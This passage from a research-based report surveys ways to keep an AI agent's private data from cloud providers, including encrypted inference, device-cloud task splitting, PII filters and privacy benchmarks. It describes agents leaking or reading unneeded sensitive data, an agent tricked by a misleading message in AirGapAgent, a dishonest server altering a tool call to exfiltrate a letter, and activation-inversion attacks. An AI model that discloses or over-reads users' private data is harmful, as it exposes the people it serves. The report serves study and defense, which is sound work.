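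Some designs avoid the approximation by sending the nonlinear steps back to the user's device, which does them exactly. *CipherGenome* (2026), built for a model of genetic sequences, takes only 6.85 seconds for 1,024 tokens. But it transfers 8.94 MB per token, or about 9 GB in total, which would be a lot for a phone's data plan.

### The price of one token

A model first processes the prompt all at once and then generates its answer token by token. Encrypted prompt processing has become much faster. *Cerium* (2025) took 295 seconds to process a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B on eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs. By November 2026, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had cut this to 25.3 seconds on eight H100s and 21.6 seconds on eight GPUs of a newer type.

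Generation is the greater obstacle, because the server must run the entire model again for every token. In 2023, doing this at all with a 7-billion-parameter model was still news, as the title *PUMA: Secure Inference of LLaMA-7B in Five Minutes* shows. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports 33 seconds per output token with HE, and slides from a later conference talk give one second on newer GPUs. The table compares these with other HE results and with three interactive systems whose figures Das and colleagues collected.

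| System | Method | Model | Machines | Time per output token | Network traffic during the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, slides | HE | Llama-2-7B | 8 RTX 5090 GPUs | 1 s | None |
| SIGMA (2024) | MPC | 7 to 13 billion parameters | Two GPU servers and a key dealer | 23–38 s | 12–19 GB |
| Park and colleagues, paper | HE | Llama-2-7B | 8 RTX 4090 GPUs | 33 s | None |
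| *PUMA* | MPC | LLaMA-7B | Three servers | 164 s | 2.1 GB |
| Yu, Ding and colleagues | HE | Llama-3-8B | One A100 GPU | 311–407 s | None |
| *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* | HE | GPT-2 small, 0.12 billion parameters | H100 GPU | 544 s | None |
| BumbleBee (2025) | HE and MPC | LLaMA-7B | The user's device and one server | 832 s | 5.6 GB |

These figures can't be used to rank the systems. Das and colleagues examined 62 systems and found that readers could directly compare only one of the 1,891 possible pairs. Figures can differ widely even for a single method. Yu, Soto and colleagues reported 1.61 minutes per token for Cachemir on an A100, while Yu, Ding and colleagues, a team with some of the same members, measured about 8.2 minutes for their own version of it on the same type of chip.

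The HE rows show no traffic because the server computes alone. But in most of these systems, the device still decrypts each result and sends the chosen token back in encrypted form. With ROSETTA's settings, one ciphertext is at most about 29 MB. The *Static Bootstrap* system is slow partly because it also keeps the step of choosing the token on the server, so the user's device can stay offline until the answer is ready.

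SIGMA's time excludes preparation. Before each query, a dealer that both servers trust must supply 255 to 419 GB of random key material. Das and colleagues project that a 70-billion-parameter model would need 1.4 TB, which would take about 20 minutes to send over a fast local network, while the calculation itself would take under two minutes. They also found that the largest model anyone had run with full cryptographic protection had stayed at 13 billion parameters since 2024, while the largest ordinary models had passed a trillion.

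Suppose the patient's agent needs 50 tokens for a tool call. At 33 seconds per token, generating it takes almost half an hour, and her task has five requests. At one second per token, it takes 50 seconds, which she might accept for a task that runs in the background.

However, both of Park and colleagues' figures apply to prompts with only 128 encrypted tokens, or about 100 words. In the paper, these tokens come at the end of a prompt of up to 4,096 tokens, and the server reads the rest. This suits a long public document followed by a short private question. But an agent's prompt is mostly private, because it contains the letter, the calendar and the history, and this private content grows with every step. Encrypting the entire pipeline is "impractical", according to the slides.

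Memory is also a problem. A model keeps intermediate results for every token it has read. In Cachemir, these take about 17 GB for 1,024 tokens when encrypted. At that rate, an agent that has read 100,000 tokens of mail and calendar entries would need about 1.7 TB for one user.

*SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026) puts the slowdown from homomorphic encryption at roughly 10,000-fold, while confidential computing on NVIDIA's chips slowed most typical queries by less than 7%.

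### What the proofs cover

A short proof shows that when a number is split into two shares, a server holding one share learns nothing about the number. Every possible number is equally consistent with that share, because some value of the other share would produce it. No amount of computing power changes this. The faster protocols add steps that also rely on ordinary cryptographic assumptions.

The weakness of this approach is that it relies on the operators' promise not to collude. Two servers in one company's data center would offer little protection. A court with authority over both operators could order them to hand over their shares, but if either has deleted its share, the remaining one is useless. In two-party systems such as BumbleBee, the user's device is one of the parties, so the user doesn't have to trust a second company, but all the traffic crosses the user's own connection.

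The security of HE rests on the difficulty of a problem called ring learning with errors. Mathematicians have shown that anyone who could read the ciphertexts could also tell pairs like (*a*, −*a*·*s* + *e*) from random ones without knowing *s*. Nobody has proved that telling them apart is hard, but engineers choose the parameters so that the best known attacks would take about 2¹²⁸ operations. Unlike trust in a chip maker, this is an assumption that any cryptographer can try to refute without access to a factory or a data center.

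The proofs usually assume the servers follow the rules. In 55 of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, the adversary is "semi-honest", meaning it runs the agreed program and only tries to learn from what it sees. For a chatbot, the main danger of a server that breaks the rules is a wrong answer, but an agent also acts on the answers. A dishonest server could run a different program on the encrypted letter, one whose output is a tool call that sends the letter to an outside address. The server still couldn't read anything, but the phone would decrypt the tool call and might carry it out. Basic HE, unlike attestation, gives the device no way to check which program the server ran. An app that asked the user before contacting a new address would reduce the risk.

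### What stays visible

Fan and colleagues' system reveals the prompt's length and the running time to the server. Das and colleagues note that systems may also reveal the number of tokens and the volume of messages, and that some papers model such leaks formally while others leave them out. *FuseFSS* (2026) acknowledges that its two-server system reveals the "shape" of the computation.

Running time reveals little about a prompt beyond its length. An HE server cannot see the text, so it cannot take a shortcut when the text is simple, and two prompts of equal length take about equally long. But length can be informative. A provider that sees a short request, then one several hundred tokens longer, then a much longer one could guess that an agent has opened a message and then a calendar. The device could pad every request to a fixed length, but at these speeds each extra token adds considerable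 delay.

As with private inference, the effects of the answer stay visible to the outside services that receive the agent's tool calls.

### Products in use

As far as the public record shows, no deployed agent runs a whole language model under HE or MPC. Al Badawi and colleagues conclude that HE is now feasible for large models but "operationally impractical for many human-facing applications". In a press release, Cornami (2025), a computing company, and its partner Desilo announced the "deployment" of an HE-based language model with "real-world speed and accuracy". This is the closest thing to a counterexample, but it is a seller's description of a model and doesn't show that a working agent exists.

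Apple uses homomorphic encryption in production for a smaller task, Enhanced Visual Search, which lets people find their photos by the landmarks in them. A model on the device first checks whether a photo is likely to contain a landmark, according to Apple's *About Enhanced Visual Search in Photos*. The device then turns that part of the picture into a list of numbers and encrypts it. Apple's server compares the encrypted list with its index of landmarks and returns an encrypted result, which only the user's devices have the key to decrypt, according to 9to5Mac.

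This is practical because the server can compare two lists with a weighted sum, using its own index entries as the weights, without a softmax or a stack of 32 layers. *Scalable Private Search with Wally* describes an Apple search system that can process eight million queries in 117 minutes, or more than 1,100 per second.

Private information retrieval, which Apple also uses, fetches an entry from a database without revealing which one. In the textbook version, the device sends an encrypted 1 for the entry it wants and an encrypted 0 for every other entry. The server multiplies each entry by its encrypted digit and adds the results, so the sum contains only the wanted entry. The server has to process the whole database every time, because skipping an entry would reveal that the user did not want it.

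An agent could use such a lookup for part of the patient's task, finding endocrinologists near her home in a directory of doctors. The directory's operator would not learn the specialty or the postcode, but it would have to be willing to pay for the extra computing.

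## Experiments on dividing work between a device and the cloud

Encrypted computation is still too slow for an agent that reads a whole mailbox. A simpler way to keep the patient's letter from the provider is to leave it on her device and have a model there read it. Models small enough to run on a device are worse at agent tasks, so researchers have measured the gap and tried several ways of using a stronger cloud model for part of the work.

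### Agents that run entirely on the device

If the model, the mailbox and the agent's software are all on the user's machine, no model provider receives any data, although outside services still receive the tool calls.

How well such an agent works depends largely on how much memory the machine has. *Should SLMs Be in the Driver's Seat?* (Radovič, Canini and Pejović, 2026) tested small language models (SLMs) on AppWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent manages a fictional person's accounts in simulated apps. No model with fewer than five billion parameters completed more than 5.9% of the tasks, and those with fewer than two billion completed none. A 12-billion-parameter model completed 73% of the standard set, but its compressed weights alone take up about 6 GB, which the researchers consider too much for a phone.

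A powerful laptop can hold a much better model. *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, August 2026) points out that this laptop-sized model had the same score as GPT-5.6 Luna, a cloud model, on the index, which combines results from several difficult tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a score of 60 for Claude Fable 5, the leading cloud model in June, though the two scores may come from different versions of the index. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the best score for a model that fits on a 128 GB laptop rose 4.7-fold in the two years to May 2026.

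Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in August 2025 that models running on one gaming GPU matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests.

Results on agent tasks suggest that this warning was justified. *MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 184 errands, using a simulated computer filled with a fictional user's mail, calendar and bank records. Claude Opus 4.6 fully completed 55.4% of the errands. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, an open model that a powerful PC could run, completed 7.6%, and a 9-billion-parameter model from the same family completed 2.7%. The larger Qwen model earned 42.5% of the available partial credit, but a partly completed errand can leave the user worse off than before, for example if the agent cancels a trip and never rebooks it.

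Newer local models do better. *AgBench* (Han and Saikumar, 2026) ran Qwen 3.8 27B on a PC with a top gaming GPU, where it completed 35 of 60 tasks, compared with 50 for a cloud model. The local model completed 9 of the 12 file-analysis tasks but only 4 of the 12 complex command-line tasks, compared with 11 for the cloud model. When eight tasks ran at once and had to share the GPU's memory, the local model's total fell from 35 to 12.

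The gap to the best cloud agents is probably larger than this, because the cloud model in the test, DeepSeek V4 Flash, is small enough to be on Hugging Face's list of models that fit on a 128 GB laptop.

Some companies already sell or give away fully local agents. JetBrains' *Junie Can Now Run Entirely on Your Mac* announced a free coding agent that sends no code off the machine, but says small models help only with "a limited set of simple tasks". The patient's task is short and mostly requires reading a letter and a calendar, so a good home PC might manage it, though her phone probably would not.

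### Minions: sharing a task to save money

Cloud providers charge by the token, so asking a question about a long document can be expensive. In *Minions*, Narayan, Biderman and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this cost by having a small local model read the document. They tested this on questions about long financial, medical and scientific documents.

In the simpler protocol, Minion, the local model, which has the document, chats with the cloud model, which has only the question. The cloud model requests information until it can give a final answer. Minion was very cheap but less accurate, because the local model had trouble with long texts and multi-part instructions. Splitting such instructions into separate requests raised the local model's performance by 56 percentage points.

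The second protocol, MinionS, therefore gives the local model only small jobs:

1. The cloud model writes a short program that will cut the document into pieces and attach a simple instruction to each, such as to extract the year's revenue. It does this without seeing the document.
2. The device runs the program, and the local model works through the pieces in parallel. For each piece it either abstains or produces an answer, an explanation and a citation. The device discards the abstentions.
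3. The cloud model reads the remaining results and either answers the question or starts another round.

These are the results with Llama-8B on the device and GPT-4o in the cloud:

| Setup | Average accuracy | Accuracy on medical documents | Average cloud cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud model alone | 72.4% | 74.8% | $0.233 |
| MinionS | 70.9% | 74.0% | $0.042 |
| Minion | 63.0% | 63.5% | $0.008 |
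| Local model alone | 44.4% | 46.8% | None |

MinionS comes close to the cloud model's accuracy for less than a fifth of the price. It also keeps most of the document on the device, but Narayan and colleagues say they do not address privacy.

If the patient's agent worked this way, the cloud model would receive her instruction and query the local model for the specialist the letter recommends. The local model might answer "endocrinologist, within two weeks", give a suspected thyroid disorder as the reason, and cite the sentence that says so. Her insurance number and date of birth would probably stay on the device, because the task does not need them. But the provider would know whose account the request came from. It would also learn the suspected diagnosis, because the protocol filters the text for relevance, and the most relevant sentence in a medical letter is often the most private.

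Han and Saikumar measured this kind of exposure by marking 527 sensitive items in their task files, such as private emails and passwords, and counting how many reached the cloud model. They also compared two ways of sharing the work. In one, a cloud agent directs the task and delegates actions to a local agent. In the other, the local agent works alone until it needs advice.

| Setup on the gaming PC | Tasks completed, of 60 | Average time on tasks that all four completed | Sensitive items that reached the cloud model |
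|---|---|---|---|
| Local only | 35 | 7.0 minutes | 0% |
| Local agent leads | 44 | 6.8 minutes | 22% |
| Cloud agent leads | 39 | 15.8 minutes | 71% |
| Cloud only | 50 | 2.1 minutes | 76% |

When the cloud agent led, delegation hardly reduced the exposure, since an agent that directs the work needs to see the files and the results. Delegation was also slow. On a second, less powerful machine, the local agent spent 93.5 minutes on preliminary checks for a task that involved editing an MP3 file's labels, and ran out of time before changing anything.

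The local-led version exposed far less data, partly because it could finish some tasks without contacting the cloud. It also completed five more tasks than the cloud-led version, but that lead is less certain because totals varied by up to six between repeated runs. On the gaming PC, its cloud bill was higher than the cloud-only agent's. How much of the patient's data reached the cloud would depend on whether the local agent got stuck and what it included when it asked for help.

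### PAPILLON and rewritten requests

*PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system that was designed mainly for privacy. A local model sits between the user and the cloud. It rewrites the user's request without the private details, sends the new version to the cloud model, and then combines the reply with the original request to produce the final answer. For example, when a user wanted to paraphrase a text message that named a customer, the rewritten request mentioned only "a customer's attire and a suit for sale".

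The test used 237 real requests from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. With Llama-3.1-8B on the local side and GPT-4o-mini in the cloud, the system's answer was at least as good as the original ChatGPT answer for 85.5% of requests, and 7.5% of the private details reached the cloud. GPT-4o-mini alone met the same standard for 88.2% of requests when it received them unchanged, and for 77.2% when the private details were simply blacked out.

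However, the local model scored 81.5% when it answered the requests by itself, so using the cloud model added only four percentage points and leaked some private details. Smaller local models need the help more, but they also leaked more. A one-billion-parameter model leaked 39.3% of the private details. Another language model scored both leakage and quality. Human raters agreed with its leakage scores 86% of the time, but with its quality judgments only about two-thirds of the time.

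PAPILLON handles single requests, so it could help the patient write one email about moving her trip, but it could not carry out the whole task. The tests also mainly counted explicit details, such as names and companies. Li and colleagues acknowledge that medical conditions are also private but harder to extract. A rewritten request asking which doctor treats a suspected thyroid disorder could contain none of the marked details and still reveal to the provider what her letter was about.

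### Placeholders and programs for multi-step agents

Rewriting works badly when an agent uses tools, because tools need exact values. If the local model turns a booking number into "a reservation", the cloud model cannot write a correct tool call. *PAAC*, the system from May 2026 that sends sanitized text to a larger model, instead replaces each private value with a labeled placeholder. To calculate what remains after rent, the cloud model can output subtract(BALANCE, RENT) without seeing either amount. The device then fills in the numbers and runs the calculation.

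The local model only flags words to hide. Ordinary software then makes the replacements, keeps a table of them, and restores the real values before each tool call. Once a value is in the table, the software hides it in every later message, even if the local model misses it. But a value the local model never flags goes to the cloud unchanged.

The PAAC team compared its system with a version of PAPILLON that it had adapted for agents. PAAC completed 73.2% of simulated airline customer-service tasks and leaked 10.7% of the private details, while the adapted PAPILLON completed 54.5% and leaked 92.4%. PAAC leaked about 20% on more open-ended tasks. PAPILLON's originally reported leakage was 7.5%, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the two tests used different tasks, ways of counting leaks and local models, and PAAC's local model had only four billion parameters.

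Hiding the widest range of details lowered PAAC's success rate on the airline tasks from 84.7% to 64.0%.

The leakage figures count only private details from the user's own request that appear word for word in what the cloud receives. Much of an agent's private material comes from its tools, as the patient's letter does, and the figures do not show how much of that would reach the cloud. The placeholders also reveal some information by design. A cloud model that sees "find a {MEDICAL_SPECIALTY} near {POSTCODE} before {DATE}" can tell that the patient needs a specialist soon, though not which kind.

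Radovič and colleagues went further and removed the cloud model from the task after planning. The cloud model writes a complete program from the user's request, and the device runs it. Whenever the program has to interpret private text, it passes one narrow question to a small local model. For the patient, the program could search her mailbox for the letter, have the local model identify the recommended specialty, look for appointments and compare them with her calendar.

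Agents completed 60.7% of the standard AppWorld tasks when a 27-billion-parameter model wrote the programs and a local model interpreted text. Without the local model, the programs completed 45.8%, while an ordinary cloud agent that read all the data completed 81.0%. On a harder set of tasks, the local model helped less, raising success from 36.2% to 41.5%.

The local model in these tests had nine billion parameters, but one with two billion did about equally well on the standard tasks. Models of that size could not complete any task when they had to run the whole agent. Answering one question about one piece of text is much easier than planning, so this design might suit a phone.

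The provider would receive the patient's instruction and learn that she wants a specialist and has a work trip. It would not receive the letter or the calendar. But when a program fails, the device sends the error report to the cloud model, which gets up to five attempts in total. Error reports often quote the value that caused the error, so a message that no clinic offers "endocrinology" would reveal the specialty.

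Hiding the data also makes errors harder to fix. When the local model could not find the information a program requested, the next program failed the same way 55.6% of the time, a higher repeat rate than for any other kind of error. The cloud model couldn't look at the text to see what had gone wrong.

As with encrypted inference, a dishonest provider could try to have the letter sent to an outside address, in this case by adding a line to the program. Limiting the addresses the program may contact would help, although a booking agent must contact some.

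### Hiding the purpose of a request

Radovič and colleagues assume that the user's instruction is not private. *Ask Without Telling* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can be a mistake. In its example, a health authority asks a cloud model how to divide scarce medical supplies among hospitals. The authority removes the hospitals' names, stock levels and demand figures, but the request still suggests that an emergency may be under way.

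In tests on 100 tasks, a cloud model's first guess at a task's purpose was right 93–99% of the time after sensitive values were removed. Mixing the real request with decoys reduced this to 3–30% but required extra requests.

The team's system, PriCon, disguises the task instead. The local model expresses the problem in mathematical terms and writes a different story with the same structure. For example, hospitals that need supplies become computing jobs that need GPUs. The cloud model solves the GPU problem, and the local model translates the method back and applies it to the real figures. If the type of calculation is also secret, PriCon can turn the allocation problem into a search for the shortest path through a network. The rate of correct guesses fell to almost zero, and the cloud model's help remained useful.

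This works for problems whose solution doesn't depend on their subject. The patient's agent could disguise her calendar conflict as, for example, a delivery that has to fit around a machine's maintenance. But it couldn't disguise the question of which doctor treats an underactive thyroid this way, because the answer depends on medical knowledge. The local model would have to answer that question itself or look it up somewhere else.

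### Cutting one model in two

Another approach, split inference, divides a single model between the device and the server. A language model is a stack of blocks, each of which takes in lists of numbers and passes new ones to the next. The device runs the first few blocks and sends the resulting numbers, called activations, to the server, which runs the rest. The device needs to store only a small part of the model, and the server never receives the prompt as text.

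The activations look meaningless to a person, but they are not encrypted, and no secret key protects them. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different texts lead to different activations. If *f* is the function from texts to activations, then

*x* ≠ *x*′ implies *f*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*′)

for practically every model of the usual type. Billions of comparisons on six models produced no two texts with the same activations. The numbers therefore contain enough information to identify the text exactly, and the team also built an algorithm that recovers it.

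In *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also recovered text, under conditions closer to real use. They studied large models that several people run together, each hosting some of the blocks. In a group of four, the last participant could recover 88.4% of the tokens in a prompt to Llama-65B, compared with 22.8% using the best earlier method. The researchers treat a phone and a cloud server as a group of two with similar risks.

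*What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) tested that case with messages from real consultations between patients and doctors. The device ran the first five blocks. With Qwen3 models of six sizes, the server recovered about 99% of the tokens, and recovering a 100-token message took less than a minute on one gaming GPU. With the smallest Falcon3 model, the server recovered about 92%.

The attack requires the server to know the weights of the blocks on the device. Some outsiders would lack these weights, but a provider that supplied the model already has them. Even partial knowledge can be enough. Qu and colleagues recovered about 85% of the tokens when a user had customized the model and kept some of the changes secret.

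In Fan and Wang's tests, adding enough random noise to the activations to prevent recovery also ruined the model's answers. Keeping more blocks on the device helped only a little. Fan and Wang propose noise calculated to disrupt recovery as much as possible while affecting the answer as little as possible. In one published example, the server recovered mostly gibberish while the model still gave a sensible reply. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove the method is safe, because an attacker who knew about the defense might adapt to it.

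The arrangement Fan and Wang studied has a more basic problem for agents, because the server chooses each word of the answer and can therefore read it without any attack. The patient's tool call would appear on the provider's server as an ordinary search for endocrinologists near her postcode. The provider could also reconstruct nearly all of her letter, so she would be little better off than with a normal cloud agent.

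### Solstone: the same model in two places

Solstone, the journal app by jer and extro, divides the work without depending on a stronger cloud model. According to sol pbc's *solstone*, the software runs in the background and records audio and screen activity. AI agents transcribe the recordings, detect meetings and produce daily summaries, and everything stays in folders on the user's computer. If the patient opened her doctor's letter on that computer, the journal would probably contain it.

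A small model on the computer normally does this work. For computers too weak to run it, jer and extro described an optional paid service in November 2026. The journal sends one piece of work, such as a text, an image or a recording, to the same model on isolated hardware in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The rest of the journal stays on the user's computer, and no outside AI company is involved. The cloud version is no more capable than the local one, so neither gives the user the abilities of a leading cloud model.

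The app does not try to remove private details before sending data to the cloud. If the patient's computer were too old, her letter would go to Azure with her name and insurance number in it, and its secrecy would depend on the hardware protections and the software inside them. The app sends one piece at a time, so the server never holds years of recordings, which limits what an intruder could find there.

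The server may hold more than the current piece, though. It keeps some material from recent prompts until newer material replaces it or the machine restarts, and a second store, for pictures, does not separate one user's journal from another's. These are among the gaps that jer and extro say they intend to close. The company can also see each user's network address and login credential because no outside relay hides them.

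Nobody outside the company has audited the design. In November the developers released a new server version that fixed two security flaws. The old version was still running while users updated their apps, and an up-to-date journal could connect to either version.

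## Experiments on sending the provider less data

A device too weak to run a useful agent can still remove unneeded personal details from what it sends. For example, a model can work out which specialist a patient should see without her name or insurance number. Software that removes such details needs far less computing power than a local model that also solves part of the task.

Article 5(1)(c) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing, a principle it calls data minimisation. An agent's purpose changes from step to step, so what is necessary changes too. A patient's insurance number is irrelevant to the search for a specialist, but the agent may need it two requests later to fill in the clinic's booking form.

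### Four ways to edit a letter

Suppose the doctor's letter contains this sentence: "Maria Lang, born 14 March 1984, insurance number 5520118, has a TSH of 9.8 and should see an endocrinologist within two weeks." TSH is a hormone, and a value this high suggests an underactive thyroid. Three common techniques would change the sentence as follows.

| Technique | What the provider receives |
|---|---|
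| Deleting identifiers | [removed], born [removed], insurance number [removed], has a TSH of 9.8 and should see an endocrinologist within two weeks. |
| Consistent stand-ins | PERSON_1, born DATE_1, insurance number ID_1, has a TSH of 9.8 and should see an endocrinologist within two weeks. |
| Generalizing details | A woman in her forties has an abnormal thyroid test and should see a hormone specialist this month. |

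Deleting data can confuse the agent. If the device also blanks out the names in the calendar, the model can't tell whether the patient or a colleague is travelling to Chicago. Stand-ins, which work like PAAC's placeholders, solve this because PERSON_1 refers to the same person in every document. But if one unedited email later shows that PERSON_1 is Maria Lang, a curious provider can identify her in all the other documents too. An app can limit this exposure by choosing new stand-ins for every task.

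Generalization keeps the text readable but loses precision. An agent that reads "this month" might book an appointment in the fourth week, even though the doctor wanted one within two weeks.

The fourth technique is to add random noise, and differential privacy is the standard way to measure how much protection the noise gives. In the local version, the device adds the noise before it sends anything. A randomized procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two possible inputs *x* and *x*′ and any set *S* of outputs,

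Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *S*]

With a small ε, the provider would receive almost the same messages whatever the secret was, so it learns little from any of them.

Suppose the device must name one of 30 medical specialties with ε = 1.1, which makes exp(ε) about 3. Randomized response, a standard procedure, would name the right specialty with probability 3/(3 + 29), or about 9%, and each wrong one with probability about 3%. The agent would look for the wrong kind of doctor about nine times out of ten. Such noise works well for statistics on millions of users, where the errors average out, but an agent acts for one person. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) rejects local differential privacy for agents because it always adds noise, whether or not the task needs the detail.

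### How much a prompt can lose

*Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) measured how many personal details software can remove from a prompt before the answer gets worse. The study used 315 real chatbot requests and 218 multiple-choice questions on medicine and law. The software could keep each personal detail, make it more general, or remove it.

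A search program started with the most heavily edited version of a prompt and restored details step by step until the model's answer was good enough. For the chatbot requests, software put the real details back into the answer, and GPT-4o then compared it with the model's answer to the unedited prompt. For the multiple-choice questions, the model had to choose the right option five times in a row. The table gives results for four of the nine models.

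| Model | Details deleted, chatbot requests | Generalized | Kept | Details deleted, multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% | 97.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% | 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% | 32.1% |

Stronger models generally needed less information, although the small GPT-4.1 nano tolerated more deletion than Claude Sonnet 4. This helps privacy because the models that need the fewest details mostly run in the cloud, while a very small model that needs more can run on the user's device.

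The multiple-choice figures are probably too favorable to the method, because Zhou and colleagues kept only questions that all nine models reliably answered correctly. An agent's prompts are also harder to trim than single questions, because a later request may need a detail that the current one doesn't.

The search can't protect anyone in practice, because it has to send the provider the original prompt and use the model's answer to check the edited one. A real device has to predict which details the model can do without. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to make this prediction in one pass, most kept more detail than GPT-5 had turned out to need. They tended to generalize details that they could have deleted.

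### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that finds personal information in text so that other software can mask it. Anyone can download the model and run it on a laptop or in a web browser. OpenAI had previously used an in-house tool of the same name to mask personal information in its training data, according to an OpenAI overview (2025).

Privacy Filter labels each token in a text as either background or part of a name, address, email address, phone number, private web address, private date, account number or secret such as a password. It processes up to 128,000 tokens in a single pass and doesn't generate text. It has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million for each token, which makes it fast.

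Recall is the share of personal details that such a filter finds, and precision is the share of its findings that are personal. In the model card, OpenAI (2026) reports a recall of 98% and a precision of 94% on a large synthetic benchmark. On a dataset of invented medical consultations and legal questions, recall was 79.5% and precision was 41.4%. Retraining the filter on a tenth of that dataset's training examples raised both to 96%.

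*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026), an outside evaluation on 32 benchmarks, found a similar recall of 81.8% on the medical texts, with a precision of 32.4%. The low precision is partly an artifact, because the dataset labels only the questioner's own details as personal and masking anyone else's counts as an error. Recall matters more here. If the filter has an 80% chance of catching each identifier and the misses are independent, it will catch every identifier in a letter containing five only about a third of the time.

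Its performance also depends on the kind of detail and the surrounding words. Uppala found that it handled email addresses and phone numbers much better than names and postal addresses. In OpenAI's tests, it found 92% of phone numbers when a phrase such as "my landline number" came first, but only 32% of those that stood alone, as they might in a spreadsheet.

Results for other alphabets conflict. In Uppala's test, the filter scored close to zero on names in Persian and Ukrainian, while OpenAI measured a recall of 86% for Arabic and 89% for Russian on its own synthetic texts. Uppala used encyclopedic writing, and OpenAI designed the filter to leave public figures alone, so the near-zero scores may exaggerate the filter's weakness in these languages.

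*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (October 2026) reports that its newer detector had the highest recall in 12 of 14 comparisons with other tools, including Privacy Filter in some cases. But recall can depend heavily on how the labels are defined. The detector found 94.9% of driver's license numbers under one set of labels and 59.8% under the benchmark's original labels.

OpenAI trained its filter to look for personal identifiers and often to keep other context, so even a perfect version would leave the patient's TSH value and the word "endocrinologist" in the letter. The filter can also hide things an agent needs. In an example email published by OpenAI, it masks the date of a product launch, so an agent asked to add the launch to a calendar would need other software to restore the date. OpenAI warns that the filter is not an anonymization tool. The company recommends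 human review for medical, legal and financial text, but such review would be hard to fit into an automated task.

### Agents that disclose too much

A filter sorts details by type, but whether an agent should share a detail depends on the task. For example, an agent should give a patient's phone number to the clinic but not to a search engine. Researchers have mostly tested this judgment by looking at what agents tell outside services and other people.

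AirGapAgent was an early attempt to enforce data minimization. Bagdasarian and colleagues gave agents invented user profiles, each a list of labeled facts, and had an outsider ask for one fact at a time. An ordinary agent based on Gemini Ultra protected 94% of the facts it should have withheld. When the outsider misrepresented the situation in a single message, the agent protected 45%.

Their remedy uses two models. The first has the full profile and the user's task, and selects the facts the task requires before any contact with the outsider. The second talks to the outsider and has only those facts, so it can't be tricked into revealing the rest. This design protected 97% of the private facts against the same attack. Bagdasarian and colleagues wanted to stop dishonest outsiders, but if the first model ran on the user's phone and the second in the cloud, the same separation would keep most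 of the profile from the provider.

In *AgentDAM*, Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues (2025) tested agents without any attacker. They set up working copies of a discussion forum, a shop and the programming site GitLab, and wrote 246 tasks for these sites. Each agent received a chat or email thread containing what it needed and an unrelated sensitive fact, such as a colleague's coming absence. It counted as a leak if the agent typed that fact into the website.

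The six agents leaked in about 10% to 46% of tasks. A prompt that explained what counts as sensitive and gave worked examples reduced GPT-4o's leak rate from 36% to 8.5%, but its task success also fell, from 45.5% to 41.5%. Most leaks happened when agents had to write free-form text. At least one agent leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, but in only one of the 26 tasks that involved adding a product to a wish list.

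Zharmagambetov and colleagues also had a separate model filter the thread beforehand. This worked poorly, although a similar step had worked in AirGapAgent. A likely reason is that AirGapAgent filtered labeled facts, which are easy to sort, while a chat mixes relevant and irrelevant information in the same sentences. The patient's letter resembles the chat more than it does a set of labeled facts.

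Newer agents still have this problem. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on 117 everyday requests in a simulated workspace, such as sending a colleague the office-supply entries from a shopping list that also included personal items. The agents leaked in 67.9% of cases on average. This figure doesn't estimate how often agents leak in everyday use, because the software that generated the scenarios favored those in which other models had leaked. Goel and Gurevych use the figures only to compare agents.

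Claude Opus 4.7 included all the required information in 81.2% of cases and leaked in 13.7%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro included it in 96.6% and leaked in 98.3%. Goel and Gurevych found that simple countermeasures cut leaks by 33 to 36 percentage points among the tasks that agents attempted and also improved task performance, so the trade-off in AgentDAM isn't inevitable.

Long tasks give an agent more chances to leak data. In a healthcare case from *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026), a model copied clinical and payment facts into an administrative handoff that did not need them. The patient's agent could make the same mistake by writing "moved because of thyroid appointment" in a calendar entry that her colleagues can open.

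### Agents that read too much

If the model runs in the cloud, any fact the agent reads is exposed to the provider, even if the agent never mentions it. Tests that measure only what appears in final messages therefore understate how much the provider receives.

*AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan et al., 2026) tracked information through every stage of 62 tasks. In one, a fictional user named Emma asks her assistant to tell her manager that she is sick. When the agent looks up her meetings and the manager's address, her calendar and mailbox also return fertility appointments and emails about IVF. Across seven models, inappropriate information appeared in the final output of 24–40% of tasks, but at some stage of 82–94%. Many of the problems came from tools that returned too much, or from users who included unnecessary details in their instructions.

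These figures come from another language model that judged each transfer of information. A simple keyword search found fewer violations, for example 53% instead of 82% for GPT-5, but both methods found far more exposure in the intermediate steps than in the final messages.

*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents choose to read data they don't need. In each of its 1,182 cases, the agent could complete the task without opening anything unnecessary. For example, it could request either the two laboratory values it needed or the entire patient record, including the national identity number and home address. Ten agents read unnecessary data in 6.8% to 52% of cases, depending on the agent.

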